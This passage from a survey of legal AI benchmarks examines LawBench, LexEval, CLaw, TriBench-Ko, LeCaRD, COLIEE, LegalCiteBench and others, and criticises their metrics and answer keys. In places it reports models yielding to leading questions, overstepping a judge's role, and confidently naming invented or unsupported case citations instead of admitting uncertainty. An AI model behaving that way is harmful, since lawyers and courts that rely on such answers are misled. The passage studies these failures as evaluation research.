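A model that gives the best advice therefore scores about half a point higher than one that gives the worst. A model can lose several times that much by not answering multiple-choice questions in the expected format.

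LawBench's ranking also depends on the number of tasks at each level. It has two memorisation tasks, ten on understanding and eight on application. In the published ranking, the legal model Wisdom-Interrogatory scores 31.41 and Fuzi-Mingcha scores 33.05. If the three levels counted equally, Wisdom-Interrogatory would lead by 31.35 to 29.16. Among the seven models from 2026 whose scores in *PoliLegalLM* appear earlier, equal weighting would move GPT-5 from third place to fifth, behind GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, because it is much weaker on the memorisation tasks.

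Interpretation makes up 73% of LegalBench's tasks. If every task counts equally, a ten-point improvement on interpretation raises a model's overall score by 7.3 points, while the same improvement on rule recall adds 0.3. If the five automatically scored task types count equally instead, either improvement adds two points. This is why GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 swapped ranks under the two methods. A firm that mainly reviews contracts might reasonably prefer the heavier weight on interpretation, but a legal aid office that has to spot legal problems in clients' accounts would not.

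### LAiW and the order of legal practice

Within weeks of LawBench's release, another Chinese team, Dai, Feng and colleagues (2023), complained in *LAiW* that computer scientists had defined the existing tasks by what was feasible, with too little regard for how lawyers reason. They instead sorted their 14 tasks by the legal syllogism. Five tasks involve collecting the premises, such as the relevant articles of law and the key facts. Six involve drawing intermediate or simple conclusions, such as the point in dispute, the charge or the outcome of a civil trial. The last three require a fuller answer, such as the court's reasoning.

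Chen's case fits this order quite well. A model would find the articles on loans and guarantees, identify the dispute over the missing 20,000 yuan, predict who wins and then write the reasons. LawBench doesn't include the last two steps. LAiW, however, doesn't test whether a model has memorised statutes or can proofread a document, and the LawBench team considers the lack of proofreading a serious gap.

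LAiW also averages the tasks within each level before averaging the three levels, so each of its three most complex tasks counts for 11% of the total, compared with 5% for each task in LawBench.

Dai and colleagues found that models seemed to handle complex work well while doing poorly on some basic tasks. They took this as a sign of weak legal logic, but the scoring may explain part of the pattern. All three complex tasks use ROUGE, while most of the others use F1, and scores on the two scales can't be compared. Legal experts' review of the models' consultations and court reasoning is stronger evidence. Fluent writing could hide gaps in the logic on lenient tasks, but on more demanding ones the answers still differed clearly from real ones.

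The levels are open to interpretation, and different benchmarks can place the same task at different levels. All the main Chinese benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 include a task on choosing the articles of law that apply to a criminal case, with data from the same 2018 competition. LawBench classes it as application, LAiW as basic information retrieval and LexEval as logical inference. A high score on this task could therefore be reported as skill in applying the law under one benchmark and as skill in retrieving information under another.

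### LexEval and LexGenius: ethics by multiple choice

LexEval, from 2024, is larger than either, with 14,150 questions in 23 tasks. Legal experts wrote ten of the tasks from scratch. Li and colleagues had criticised earlier benchmarks for using too many different metrics, so they used only accuracy and ROUGE-L. The scores are tidier as a result, but still not comparable across tasks. GPT-4 scored 96.2 on recognising names and other entities but only 16.0 on writing a judicial analysis. Baichuan-13B-base, a model without chat training, scored 27.8 on the same writing task. GPT-4 was far ahead overall, so its low score there probably reflects the limits of ROUGE-L more than its ability at legal analysis.

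LexEval's main addition is ethics, which earlier Chinese benchmarks had largely ignored. Its 2,500 ethics questions cover bias and discrimination, morality, and privacy. GPT-4 answered 65.2% of the bias questions correctly, while Qwen-14B-Chat, second in the overall ranking, answered only 29.2% correctly. Low scores are worrying, but high scores are harder to interpret because a model that picks the right option on privacy might still copy a witness's home address into a draft judgment.

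In December 2025, *LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach further. It criticizes existing benchmarks for looking at outcomes and overlooking the stages of legal reasoning. It divides legal ability into seven dimensions, eleven tasks and twenty abilities, including ethical judgment and the social effects of law. To limit data leakage, the questions draw on recent exams and court cases instead of existing datasets. Yet all 8,385 questions are multiple-choice, so even the "judicial practice" dimension requires no written decision. The score records only which option a model chose, which makes it as much a measure of outcomes as any score in LawBench.

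A language model also helped to write the questions. It turned exam questions with several correct options into questions with one, and generated the questions on ethics and society. Master's students in law then reviewed them. Review is a sensible precaution, but reasonable lawyers disagree more about ethics than about time limits, so the answer key for the ethics questions partly reflects what a model generated and a few students accepted.

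LexGenius includes a human score, which many legal benchmarks lack. Six legal professionals averaged 87.6%, while the best of twelve models, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 64.5%. On applying the law, the scores were 89% and 46%. But the results don't show how far the leading models of late 2026 are from human lawyers, because R1 dates from January 2025 and the only OpenAI models tested were two small ones, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

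### Answer keys that age

All these benchmarks depend on answer keys, which can become wrong when legislators change the law. For example, the key to LawBench's question about the director who also becomes manager is Article 114 of China's Company Law. That answer was correct in September 2023, but China's legislature revised the law that December. The revision deleted 16 articles and added or modified 228, according to *Chinese Company Law Amendment* (2024), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper.

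In the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023), Article 127 contains the rule about directors who serve as managers, and Article 114 now covers who convenes and chairs the shareholders' meeting. The revision had been in force for four months when the LawBench paper appeared at a conference in November 2024.

The error in the outdated key would hardly affect a model's score, because the task uses ROUGE-L and the article number is only a small part of the reference answer, a full sentence that also restates the rule. In the English translation, that sentence has 27 words. A model that wrote the same sentence with "127" in place of "114" would match 26 of them and score about 96. A model that cited Article 12, which would be wrong under either version, would get the same score.

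A recitation task would lower the up-to-date model's score much more. If asked for the text of Article 114, the model would describe shareholders' meetings, and its answer would share almost no wording with an old reference answer about managers.

Sometimes a rule's content changes along with its number. Until the end of 2020, a Chinese guarantor whose contract didn't specify the kind of guarantee had joint liability. The Civil Code reversed this, so the C-Eval question about Wei's sister would have had the opposite answer a few years earlier. Updating every old answer wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a judge would generally still apply the old rule if Chen had made the loan in 2019 and it had fallen due that year.

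Questions about statutes need a date because laws change. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *CLAW* that questions in LawBench and LexEval often omit the date. Their benchmark, CLaw, covers all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 versions, split into 64,849 entries, down to single paragraphs and subparagraphs. In one task, the model receives the text of a provision with the name and version of the law, and has to identify the provision's location. In the other, it receives the location and has to recite the text. Each question names a version, so a later amendment doesn't make its answer wrong.

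Ten models from early 2025 did badly. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best at locating provisions, named the right article 58.8% of the time. Average accuracy for paragraphs was about a third of that for articles. When reciting provisions, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave outdated wording, mixed in text from other articles or refused to quote a public law. LexEval had found a similar weakness a year earlier. On its 300 questions about how the law has changed over time, none of the 15 best models reached 20%.

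CLaw also offers some evidence on LawBench's assumption that memory matters for harder legal work. Xu and colleagues gave the same ten models 254 guiding cases from China's Supreme People's Court and had a model grade their reasoning. The grades had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy in locating the right article, and 0.70 with accuracy down to the paragraph. This supports the assumption, but with ten models the 0.61 correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Doubao, which was best at locating articles, ranked only seventh in reasoning.

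A judge can look up a statute, so perfect recall isn't essential, but a search doesn't always show which version applies. Xu and colleagues note that several versions of the same law circulate online and that search results easily mix them up. CLaw's prompts avoid this problem by stating the version, whereas in Chen's case the judge would have to work it out from the date on the loan note.

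## Measuring case summarisation

Suppose the court orders Wei to repay Chen but dismisses the claim against Wei's sister, who guaranteed the debt, because Chen sued more than six months after the due date. To help a lawyer advising another guarantor, a summary would have to give the facts the court found, the articles it applied, its reasoning, its holding and the outcome. The holding is the legal point the court decided, here that a guarantee lapses if the creditor sues too late. The outcome is what happens to the parties. A summary that mentioned only the order against Wei would be accurate but wouldn't help this lawyer.

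Researchers who work with judgments use similar lists. The annotators for *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), for example, check a summary for key points, legal issues and essential facts. The right length is less clear. *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Indian Supreme Court judgments average about 4,400 words and their official summaries about 840. Switzerland's highest court publishes proportionally much shorter summaries, on average about one twenty-sixth as long as the decision.

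### A fire in Shanghai

LawBench's summarisation task uses news reports instead of judgments and asks for a single sentence. The example printed in *LawBench* is about a fire at a company in Shanghai. Residents told a newspaper about the fire at around nine in the morning. The fire service said it had started at about 8:33, was under control and had hurt nobody. The reference answer says that a fire broke out at around nine, with thick smoke. A summary that gave the earlier time and mentioned that nobody was hurt would be better than the reference answer, but would probably lose points.

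Fei and colleagues justify the task by saying that legal summaries usually cover the key facts, the points in dispute, the legal principles and the result. The fire report has no dispute, legal principle or judgment. The scores are also unstable. Fuzi-Mingcha ranked first among the eight models with detailed results, at 54.32, but last, at 31.43, when the prompt included one worked example.

LegalBench has no summarisation task at all.

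### How ROUGE-L rewards the wrong summary

LawBench scores this task with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's text and the reference, even if other words come in between. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the model's text, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score, F, combines precision and recall in the same way as F1.

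Take the reference "the court found the contract void", which has six words, and two possible summaries:

| Model's text | Longest shared sequence | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the court found the contract not void | the court found the contract void | 6/7 | 6/6 | 0.92 |
| the judge held the agreement invalid | the, the | 2/6 | 2/6 | 0.33 |

The first summary reverses the holding but scores 0.92, while the second states it correctly in different words and scores 0.33. A reversal lowers the score even less in longer texts. If a model reproduced an 840-word summary exactly but added one "not", its score would fall from 1 to 0.9994.

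Related metrics have similar problems. ROUGE-1 counts shared words in any order, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning, so a summary can get some credit for using "judge" where the reference uses "court", but adding or omitting a single "not" still has little effect on the score.

ROUGE is nevertheless easy to compute and gives the same result every time. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025), about 95% of papers proposing a method for summarising legal texts report ROUGE scores. Most real summaries don't reverse the holding, so average scores over many judgments might still rank better systems higher. Researchers can test this by comparing the scores with lawyers' ratings of the same summaries.

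### What lawyers thought of the summaries

In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked two recent law graduates and a senior law lecturer to rate seven systems' summaries of five Indian judgments. The experts gave each summary marks from 0 to 5 for how well it represented the facts, statutes, precedents, arguments, reasoning and final judgment, and an overall mark. The table compares some of their average marks with ROUGE-L scores for the six systems that have both. The ROUGE-L scores come from a larger set of 100 judgments.

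| System | ROUGE-L | Experts: final judgment | Experts: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSDR | 0.270 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| SummaRuNNer | 0.274 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| CaseSummarizer | 0.279 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Gist | 0.308 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| BART-MCS | 0.330 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Legal-Pegasus | 0.341 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The ROUGE-L and expert rankings are almost opposites. DSDR, which picks sentences from the judgment, had the lowest ROUGE-L score and the highest overall mark from the experts. Legal-Pegasus had the highest ROUGE-L score, but the experts gave it only 1.4 out of 5 for conveying what the court decided.

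For each system, Shukla and colleagues also calculated how closely each metric's scores for five summaries followed the experts' overall marks. The average correlation was 0.132 for ROUGE-L, 0.212 for ROUGE-1, 0.208 for ROUGE-2 and 0.067 for BERTScore. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.) With only five judgments per system, these figures are very rough. The experts didn't fully agree with one another either; their average correlation was 0.525. All seven systems are also much weaker than today's models, so the study is more useful for assessing the metrics than for assessing what AI can now do.

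A Swiss study, *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues, 2024), used newer models and more summaries. It collected about 20,000 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court with their headnotes, the short official summaries that lawyers use to find relevant cases. Two lawyers on the team rated 189 headnotes written by models, and DeepSeek V3 graded the same headnotes under the same instructions. ROUGE-L scores and DeepSeek V3's grades each had a correlation of 0.26 with the lawyers' ratings.

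This weakens one of the study's main conclusions. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Swiss headnotes scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ROUGE-L (28.0 to 27.7), but much lower with the model grader (31.4 to 41.3). Rolshoven and colleagues conclude that large general models write more legally accurate headnotes. They may be right, but the evidence comes from a grader whose scores tracked the lawyers' scores no better than ROUGE-L did. The grader was stricter than the lawyers, giving almost 12 points out of 100 less on average, whereas GPT-4o had been too lenient with the Polish judgments.

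Neither the lawyers nor the grader saw the decisions. They treated the official headnote as ideal and marked down any departure from it. A third lawyer then read six of the decisions in full and found that the Qwen model had cited a relevant human rights treaty missing from the headnote, which would have counted against it in the comparison. It had also cited wrong provisions and drawn conclusions that weren't in the decision, while Claude sometimes contradicted the court.

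The study does not measure how closely two lawyers would agree on the same headnote, so it is hard to say how high the correlations could have been. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) avoids this problem by having three legal professionals assess the summaries of each of 100 judgments.

Other studies give mixed results. In *An Evaluation Framework for Legal Document Summarization* (2022), which used Indian and Australian cases, the best automatic metric correlated at only 0.185 on average with people's ratings of relevance. *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) reports much higher correlations for ROUGE-L on legal documents, between 0.6 and 0.8, but they weren't statistically significant. Model graders sometimes do better than in the Swiss study. In *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), which summarises Indian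 consumer disputes, GPT-4o mini's marks correlated with human marks at 0.43 to 0.52 on four criteria. The correlation was lowest for whether the summary stated the issues accurately, which a lawyer would probably care about most.

### Checking facts instead of words

Several newer methods check a summary's content instead of its wording. One of the simplest, which *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) applies to Indian judgments, calculates the share of names in the summary that also appear in the judgment. It catches an invented witness if the program recognises names reliably. But if Chen lent Wei the money, a summary with "Wei lent Chen the money" would still get full marks.

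SummaC, a program that estimates whether the source text supports each sentence of a summary, could in principle detect the swap. But *A Comparative Study* found little or no relationship between SummaC's scores and human ratings of legal summaries. This may be partly because a holding often depends on several passages that are far apart in the text.

Other programs split a summary into single claims and check each one against outside sources, whereas many earlier studies counted anything missing from the source document as an invention. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applied four of these programs to general summaries and found that no model came first on all four. A summary of a judgment, however, should be checked against the judgment itself. If the court in the tile case had misread the inspection log and found a gap of twelve months instead of fourteen, an accurate summary would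 give the gap as twelve.

But checking claims doesn't reveal what a summary leaves out. One way to find omissions is to ask questions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a method by Xu and Ashley in which a language model writes questions about a case and compares the answers from a lawyer's summary with those from the model's summary. A question about whether Wei's sister has to pay would expose the incomplete summary at the start of this section. The omission goes unnoticed if no question covers her, and the lawyer's summary can't provide a reference answer on a point it leaves out.

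A checklist makes the questions the same for every case. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used one with 26 items, including the filing date, the parties, the remedies sought and any settlement terms. The team tested 12 models on 100 American civil rights cases, some with files of about 512,000 tokens. A language model extracted the details for each item from the tested model's summary and from a legal expert's, then compared them. Because 78% of the experts' summaries also contained facts outside the checklist, the team scored those facts separately.

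Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the checklist, with an F1 of 59.1. Its precision was 66.6 and its recall 55.3, and for ten of the twelve models precision was at least ten points higher than recall. Dou and colleagues conclude that models leave out important information more often than they invent it. This is plausible, but precision also falls when a model includes a true detail that the expert left out, so it isn't a direct measure of invention. Some of the omissions come from the models writing shorter summaries. On the longest cases, experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800.

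The scores for individual items are more useful to a court than the total score. Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date, but between 0 and 0.12 for the three settlement items. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so missing them hardly affected the total, even though the settlement is what ends such a case. When models instead read the files in sections and filled in the checklist as they went, their recall was 28 points higher on average, but they also carried early mistakes forward.

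The automatic checker made mistakes too. Dou and colleagues had people judge the same comparisons and tested five models as checkers. For items with a single value, such as a date, the models agreed with people on how the two versions were related in only 57% to 74% of cases.

### TriBench-Ko: can a model notice what is missing?

A model that checks summaries has to notice omissions. *TriBench-Ko* tests this directly by giving models a Korean court decision and a finished summary and asking whether the summary is right.

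Summarisation is one of the benchmark's four judicial tasks. In the others, the model judges whether a list contains the relevant precedents, whether a legal issue arises, and what a piece of evidence is meant to prove. The 1,414 yes-or-no items cover ten areas of law. One annotator wrote them from published decisions and put a particular kind of error in each false statement. A former judge checked that the instructions were realistic, and three attorneys reviewed the texts and labels. The team dropped items it couldn't agree on. The decisions came from a collection of standard cases for bar candidates, so they are representative but also likely to appear in training data.

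The benchmark covers eight risks. The table gives the score of the best model, GPT-5.4, and the average across all 13 models. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" and "no", so a model that always answers "yes" gets about 0.33.

| Risk | What goes wrong | GPT-5.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model accepts invented facts, cases or provisions | 0.933 | 0.715 |
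| Omission | It accepts a text that lacks something legally essential | 0.533 | 0.450 |
| Statutory misapplication | It accepts the wrong provision | 0.822 | 0.592 |
| Demographic bias | Its answer changes with a party's gender, nationality or social status | 0.845 | 0.696 |
| Overcompliance | It gives in to a leading question | 0.830 | 0.646 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Its answer changes with the wording | 0.923 | 0.662 |
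| Nondeterminism | Its answer changes when the same prompt is repeated | 0.920 | 0.663 |
| Adjudicative overreach | It accepts a text that takes over the judge's role | 0.877 | 0.671 |

In the tests of bias and consistency, a model got credit only if it was right every time, for example on all five repetitions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.835 overall, ahead of its smaller version (0.781) and Qwen3.5-9B (0.771). The Korean model A.X-3.1-Light came last with 0.342 because it answered yes to everything. Most of the models tested are small, so the averages are a poor guide to what leading models can do.

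Summarisation was the easiest of the four tasks on average, and finding precedents was the hardest. But accuracy on summarisation varied widely by kind of error. The models were right 86.3% of the time on summaries with invented content and 60.0% of the time on summaries with omissions. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58.2% in both cases. With 55 judgments per model, the advantage on omissions is one extra correct answer.

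A mortgage case shows the difference. The Korean Supreme Court rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back, holding that the contract was void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to understand it. A.X-3.1-Light accepted a summary that said the Supreme Court had agreed with the lower court. GPT-4o accepted one that argued that a different legal result would be fairer. Qwen3.5-9B accepted one that stated the holding correctly but left out the evidence of incapacity and the reasons the lower court was wrong, omissions that someone who had read only the summary would have no reason to suspect.

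The prompts may explain some of the poor results on omissions. *TriBench-Ko*'s printed examples for this case ask whether the summary is "accurate", and a summary can be accurate without being complete. If the omission items used the same wording, Qwen's "yes" was defensible, although it is wrong according to the answer key. The models also had to answer with a single word, which left no room to compare the summary with the decision point by point. A checklist that included the court's reply to the lower court would at least have specified what to look for.

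## Measuring case retrieval and citation

In the summarisation tests, the model receives a decision that someone has already found. A lawyer for the owner of the damaged car would first have to search for useful decisions, and C-Eval, LawBench and LegalBench don't test that. They either put the text in the prompt or leave the model to rely on memory. This is partly because testing a search requires a large collection of documents, a program that searches it, and some way of knowing which documents a good search should find.

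Three LegalBench tasks come close to measuring case retrieval and citation. In one, the model reads a sentence from a court opinion and names the case that should be cited with it, and the reply counts as correct if it contains the right name. In another, the model decides whether a given citation is the right one. Both are rule-recall tasks, so the model must answer from memory. The third, SCALR, has 571 items, each with a legal question and several holdings, and the model picks the holding that best answers the question. This resembles the end of a search, when a lawyer chooses among a handful of candidates, but SCALR supplies the candidates, so the model doesn't have to find them.

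### Scoring a ranked list

A case retrieval test starts with a query, usually the facts of a new case. A search program compares the query with a pool of earlier decisions, called candidates, and returns a list with the most relevant first. Lawyers have already labeled some of the candidates by their relevance to the query. The score depends on how well the list matches their labels.

Suppose the query is the case of the fallen tile, and the labels run from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). The program returns these five decisions:

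| Rank | Decision | Label | Label ÷ log₂(rank + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tile maker sues a builder over an unpaid bill | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A shop sign falls on a parked car after the owner skipped inspections | 3 | 1.89 |
| 3 | A brick from a façade injures a pedestrian | 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | A driver sues a management company over parking fees | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Ice slides off a roof onto a bicycle | 1 | 0.39 |

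The pool also contains a decision about a falling window pane, with a label of 2, which the program missed.

Recall at *k* is the share of all relevant decisions that appear in the first *k* places. If every label above 0 counts as relevant, there are four relevant decisions. Three of them are in the list, so recall at 5 is 3/4, or 0.75. Recall at 3 is 0.5 and recall at 1 is 0.

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes account of the order and of how relevant each decision is. The last column divides each label by a number that grows with the rank, so a decision counts for less the further down it stands. The column adds up to 3.28. The best possible list would have the labels 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 5.69 after the same division:

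NDCG at 5 = 3.28 / 5.69 ≈ 0.58

If the sign, the brick and the ice had taken the first three places, recall at 5 would still be 0.75, but NDCG would rise to 0.84. A judge who reads only the first few results would notice the difference. Recall matters more when the search program passes a hundred decisions to a second, slower program for closer reading, because the second program can correct the order but can't recover a decision that the first one missed.

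### LeCaRD: relevance in Chinese criminal cases

The tile maker's lawsuit shares a striking word with the query but has no bearing on it. In criminal law, similar wording can be much harder to tell apart from legal relevance. Suppose the worker accused of taking forty phones was in charge of the warehouse, so that the offence is embezzlement. A judgment about a cleaner who took phones from a warehouse would read almost the same but concern theft. A judgment about a cashier who pocketed the day's takings would share few words with the query but might be more useful.

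LeCaRD, the first case retrieval dataset for Chinese law, builds this distinction into its labels. It has 107 queries with 100 candidates each, and covers 20 criminal charges. *LeCaRDv2* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger successor, with 800 queries and 55,192 candidates taken from 4.3 million criminal judgments, and covers 50 charges. When the experts compare the basic facts of two cases, they give a 2 out of 4 for similar events with different legal elements, and a 3 for the same legal elements in different events. They also compare the circumstances that affect the sentence and any disputes over procedure, then give an overall label.

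Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that a passage may sound right but be irrelevant because it comes from another jurisdiction or period, where a different rule applies.

Reading all 55,192 judgments for each of the 800 queries was impractical, so Li and colleagues used three search methods to propose 100 candidates per query. The first compared words, the second used a language model to compare meaning, and the third looked for shared articles of law. The third method weighted each article by the logarithm of the ratio of all judgments in the collection to those citing the article, so an article cited in one judgment in a thousand counted about ten times as much as one cited in half of them. Three ranking programs then cut the 100 candidates to 30, and three experts labelled each of those.

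The 41 experts had all passed China's legal qualification exam, but they often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of high quality, though researchers usually call such a value moderate. The experts may have rushed, since they earned $6.60 for each task of one query and thirty candidates.

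BM25, a decades-old formula for matching words, found 62.6% of the relevant cases in its first 100 results. Without special training, the best language model found only 37.5%. After training on 640 of the queries, the best model found 42.1% on the other 160, compared with 60.5% for BM25. It beat BM25 only in longer lists, finding 81.7% of the relevant cases in the first 1,000 results, compared with 70.2% for BM25.

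This result is surprising for a dataset designed around legal relevance. The labelling may explain part of it, because BM25 helped choose which cases the experts read, and a case without a label counts as irrelevant. On average, about 21 of the 30 candidates for a query were relevant, so the pool probably holds many more relevant cases that nobody labelled. The language models were also small and dated from 2023 or earlier.

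LeCaRDv2 scores can come from either of two tests. According to *JUREX-4E* (2025), some researchers search a subset of 1,390 candidates and report NDCG, while others search the full pool and report recall at 100 to 1,000.

### COLIEE: finding what a judge cited

In the Canadian case retrieval task at COLIEE, an annual competition, the organisers remove the citations from a Federal Court of Canada decision, and programs have to find the cases it cited. Those citations serve as the relevance labels, so lawyers don't have to write any. *UQLegalAI@COLIEE2025* (2025) reports that the documents average about 30,000 tokens, with one case of 680,000, and that each query has about four cited cases.

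Citations are an imperfect guide to relevance. A judge may cite one of five equally good precedents, or cite a case on a routine point of procedure unrelated to the facts. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which has 532 research questions and 588 Canadian documents, reports that automatic scoring penalised systems for finding other relevant cases. It argues that experts have to assess the results.

COLIEE scores the Canadian task with F1 because a program must decide how many cases to return. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning program in 2026, which scored 0.422. Fewer than half the cases it returned were correct, and it missed more than half of those it should have found. The main difficulty was narrowing down the candidates. The better of the team's two first-stage searches had a recall of 0.85 in its top 200 results but only 0.45 in its top 10. Its recall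 for the top result alone was 0.11, but the maximum for a query with four cited cases is 0.25.

The team also discarded every candidate that served as a query elsewhere in the competition, because such cases are rarely correct answers. This made sense for the competition, but a lawyer searching a database could not filter cases this way. Some of the score therefore reflects knowledge of how the organisers built the test.

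In another COLIEE task, the program answers a yes-or-no legal question and returns the articles of the Japanese Civil Code that support the answer. In 2026 Ngo and colleagues' best run answered 78 of 82 questions correctly and found every relevant article. But its F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, was only 0.22, which implies that about one in twenty of the articles it returned was relevant. The runner-up answered 74 questions correctly with an F2 of 0.78, which implies that about two in five of its articles were relevant. A judge who has to cite the right article might well prefer the runner-up.

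### LegalBench-RAG: finding a clause

Many legal products combine a search with a language model that writes an answer from the results. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the models that sat the Polish judges' exam used it. Pipitone and Alami (2024), in *LegalBench-RAG*, built a test for the search half from four datasets that LegalBench also uses, including the contract collections CUAD and MAUD. It has 714 documents, with almost 80 million characters in all, and nearly 6,900 queries. (The paper gives two totals, 6,858 and 6,889, because it counts one dataset in two ways.)

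One query is whether a promotion agreement between Exact Sciences and Pfizer includes a right of first refusal, first offer or first negotiation. In LegalBench, the model would see a clause and answer yes or no. In this test, the search program has to find the relevant passage, characters 51,520 to 52,804 of the contract. The test measures what share of the relevant text is in the program's first *k* passages, and how much irrelevant text comes with it.

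Pipitone and Alami tried four set-ups on a smaller version with 776 queries. The paper's tables and text are inconsistent about which worked best, but all four did far better on privacy policies than on merger agreements. The first 64 passages retrieved contained 66% to 84% of the relevant text for the policies, and only 26% to 31% for the agreements. They attribute the gap to technical jargon. Length is probably another cause, since the merger agreements are on average about fourteen times as long.

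The queries are easier than many real requests in one respect, because each names the contract to search. They also come from clauses that annotators had marked, so the answer is always in the document, and a program that can't tell when a contract has no audit clause would lose no points. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to ordinary research with two tests, one on bar exam questions and one on housing statutes. Their annotators worked through steps like those of a lawyer looking up the law.

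A bad search can also spoil the written answer. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) combined several search programs with several language models and found that search quality affected the results most. Failed searches led to most of the false statements.

### LegalCiteBench: citing from memory

People also ask chatbots for authorities when the chatbot has no legal database to search. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested what happens then. They took 1,000 American court opinions from the past decade, which they call root cases, and made 23,646 items for five tasks:

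- **Retrieval (4,899 items).** The model reads a lawyer's question based on a root case and lists the authorities that the court cited.
- **Completion (4,899).** The question already includes two to four of those citations, and the model supplies the rest.
- **Error detection (5,474).** The model checks a citation in a paragraph of legal analysis and corrects any wrong volume, page or series of law reports.
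- **Case matching (1,997).** The model identifies the root case from an anonymous account of its facts.
- **Verification (6,377).** The model says whether a named case supports a legal principle, and names the right case if it doesn't.

GPT-4o mini graded the answers of 21 models. The table shows seven of these models, with scores out of 100. The last column is the misleading answer rate.

| Model | Retrieval | Completion | Error detection | Case matching | Verification | Misleading (%) |
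|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 44.9 | 41.6 | 70.4 | 96.8 |
| o4-mini | 5.7 | 4.1 | 46.7 | 42.4 | 80.1 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2 | 3.7 | 46.9 | 41.1 | 89.9 | 98.2 |
| SaulLM-54B | 3.8 | 4.1 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 82.1 | 97.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 43.4 | 39.0 | 96.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.8 | 1.7 | 55.0 | 74.0 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.1 | 4.5 | 58.1 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 94.6 |

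No model reached 7 points on retrieval or completion, though a good lawyer with a database might not score very high either. In one item, the client was a passenger in a car that New Jersey police searched without a warrant. The reference answer lists more than a dozen citations, but another lawyer could make the same argument with other cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into those that were invented, garbled, real but irrelevant, and real and possibly relevant. A low score can reflect any of these four kinds of citation.

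The misleading answer rate covers only answers that scored 40 or less on the retrieval, completion and matching tasks. It is the share of those answers that named a specific authority instead of admitting uncertainty, not the share of all answers that were wrong. Claude's rate of 96.8% means that it nearly always named an authority when it scored that low. The prompt's instruction to list the relevant citations directly encouraged this.

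Chen and colleagues tested a different instruction, telling three open models not to guess and to say when they couldn't verify a citation. The rate fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but barely changed for Mistral-7B. None of the three got noticeably more citations right.

The marking scheme undermines the study's further conclusion that models check citations better than they produce them. In case matching, naming the wrong case earns 2 marks out of 5, or 40 points. Fifteen of the 21 models scored between 39 and 44, about what they would get for naming the wrong case every time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a tiny model, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this task by 12 points, which suggests that the grader also made mistakes. In error detection, a model that approved every citation would score about 60 if half of them were correct, and only SaulLM, a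 model with legal training, scored higher.

Models appear to do best at verification, but the question can contain the answer. The published example describes what the Utah Supreme Court held in a probate case, names the case, and then asks whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas hospital case for the same principle. A model can find the correct case by reading the first line.

The retrieval scores are thus a better reason than the checking scores for lawyers not to take citations from a model's memory. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test doesn't cover products that search a legal database.

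### Invented and unsupported citations

Companies that sell such products once promised that a database would solve the problem, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and colleagues tested this claim in 2024 with just over 200 legal questions, 20 of which came from LegalBench's rule_qa task. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said.

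By this definition, the three tools tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. These figures are out of date, since LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool by the time the study appeared. They also depend on the mix of questions, 22 of which deliberately contained a false premise.

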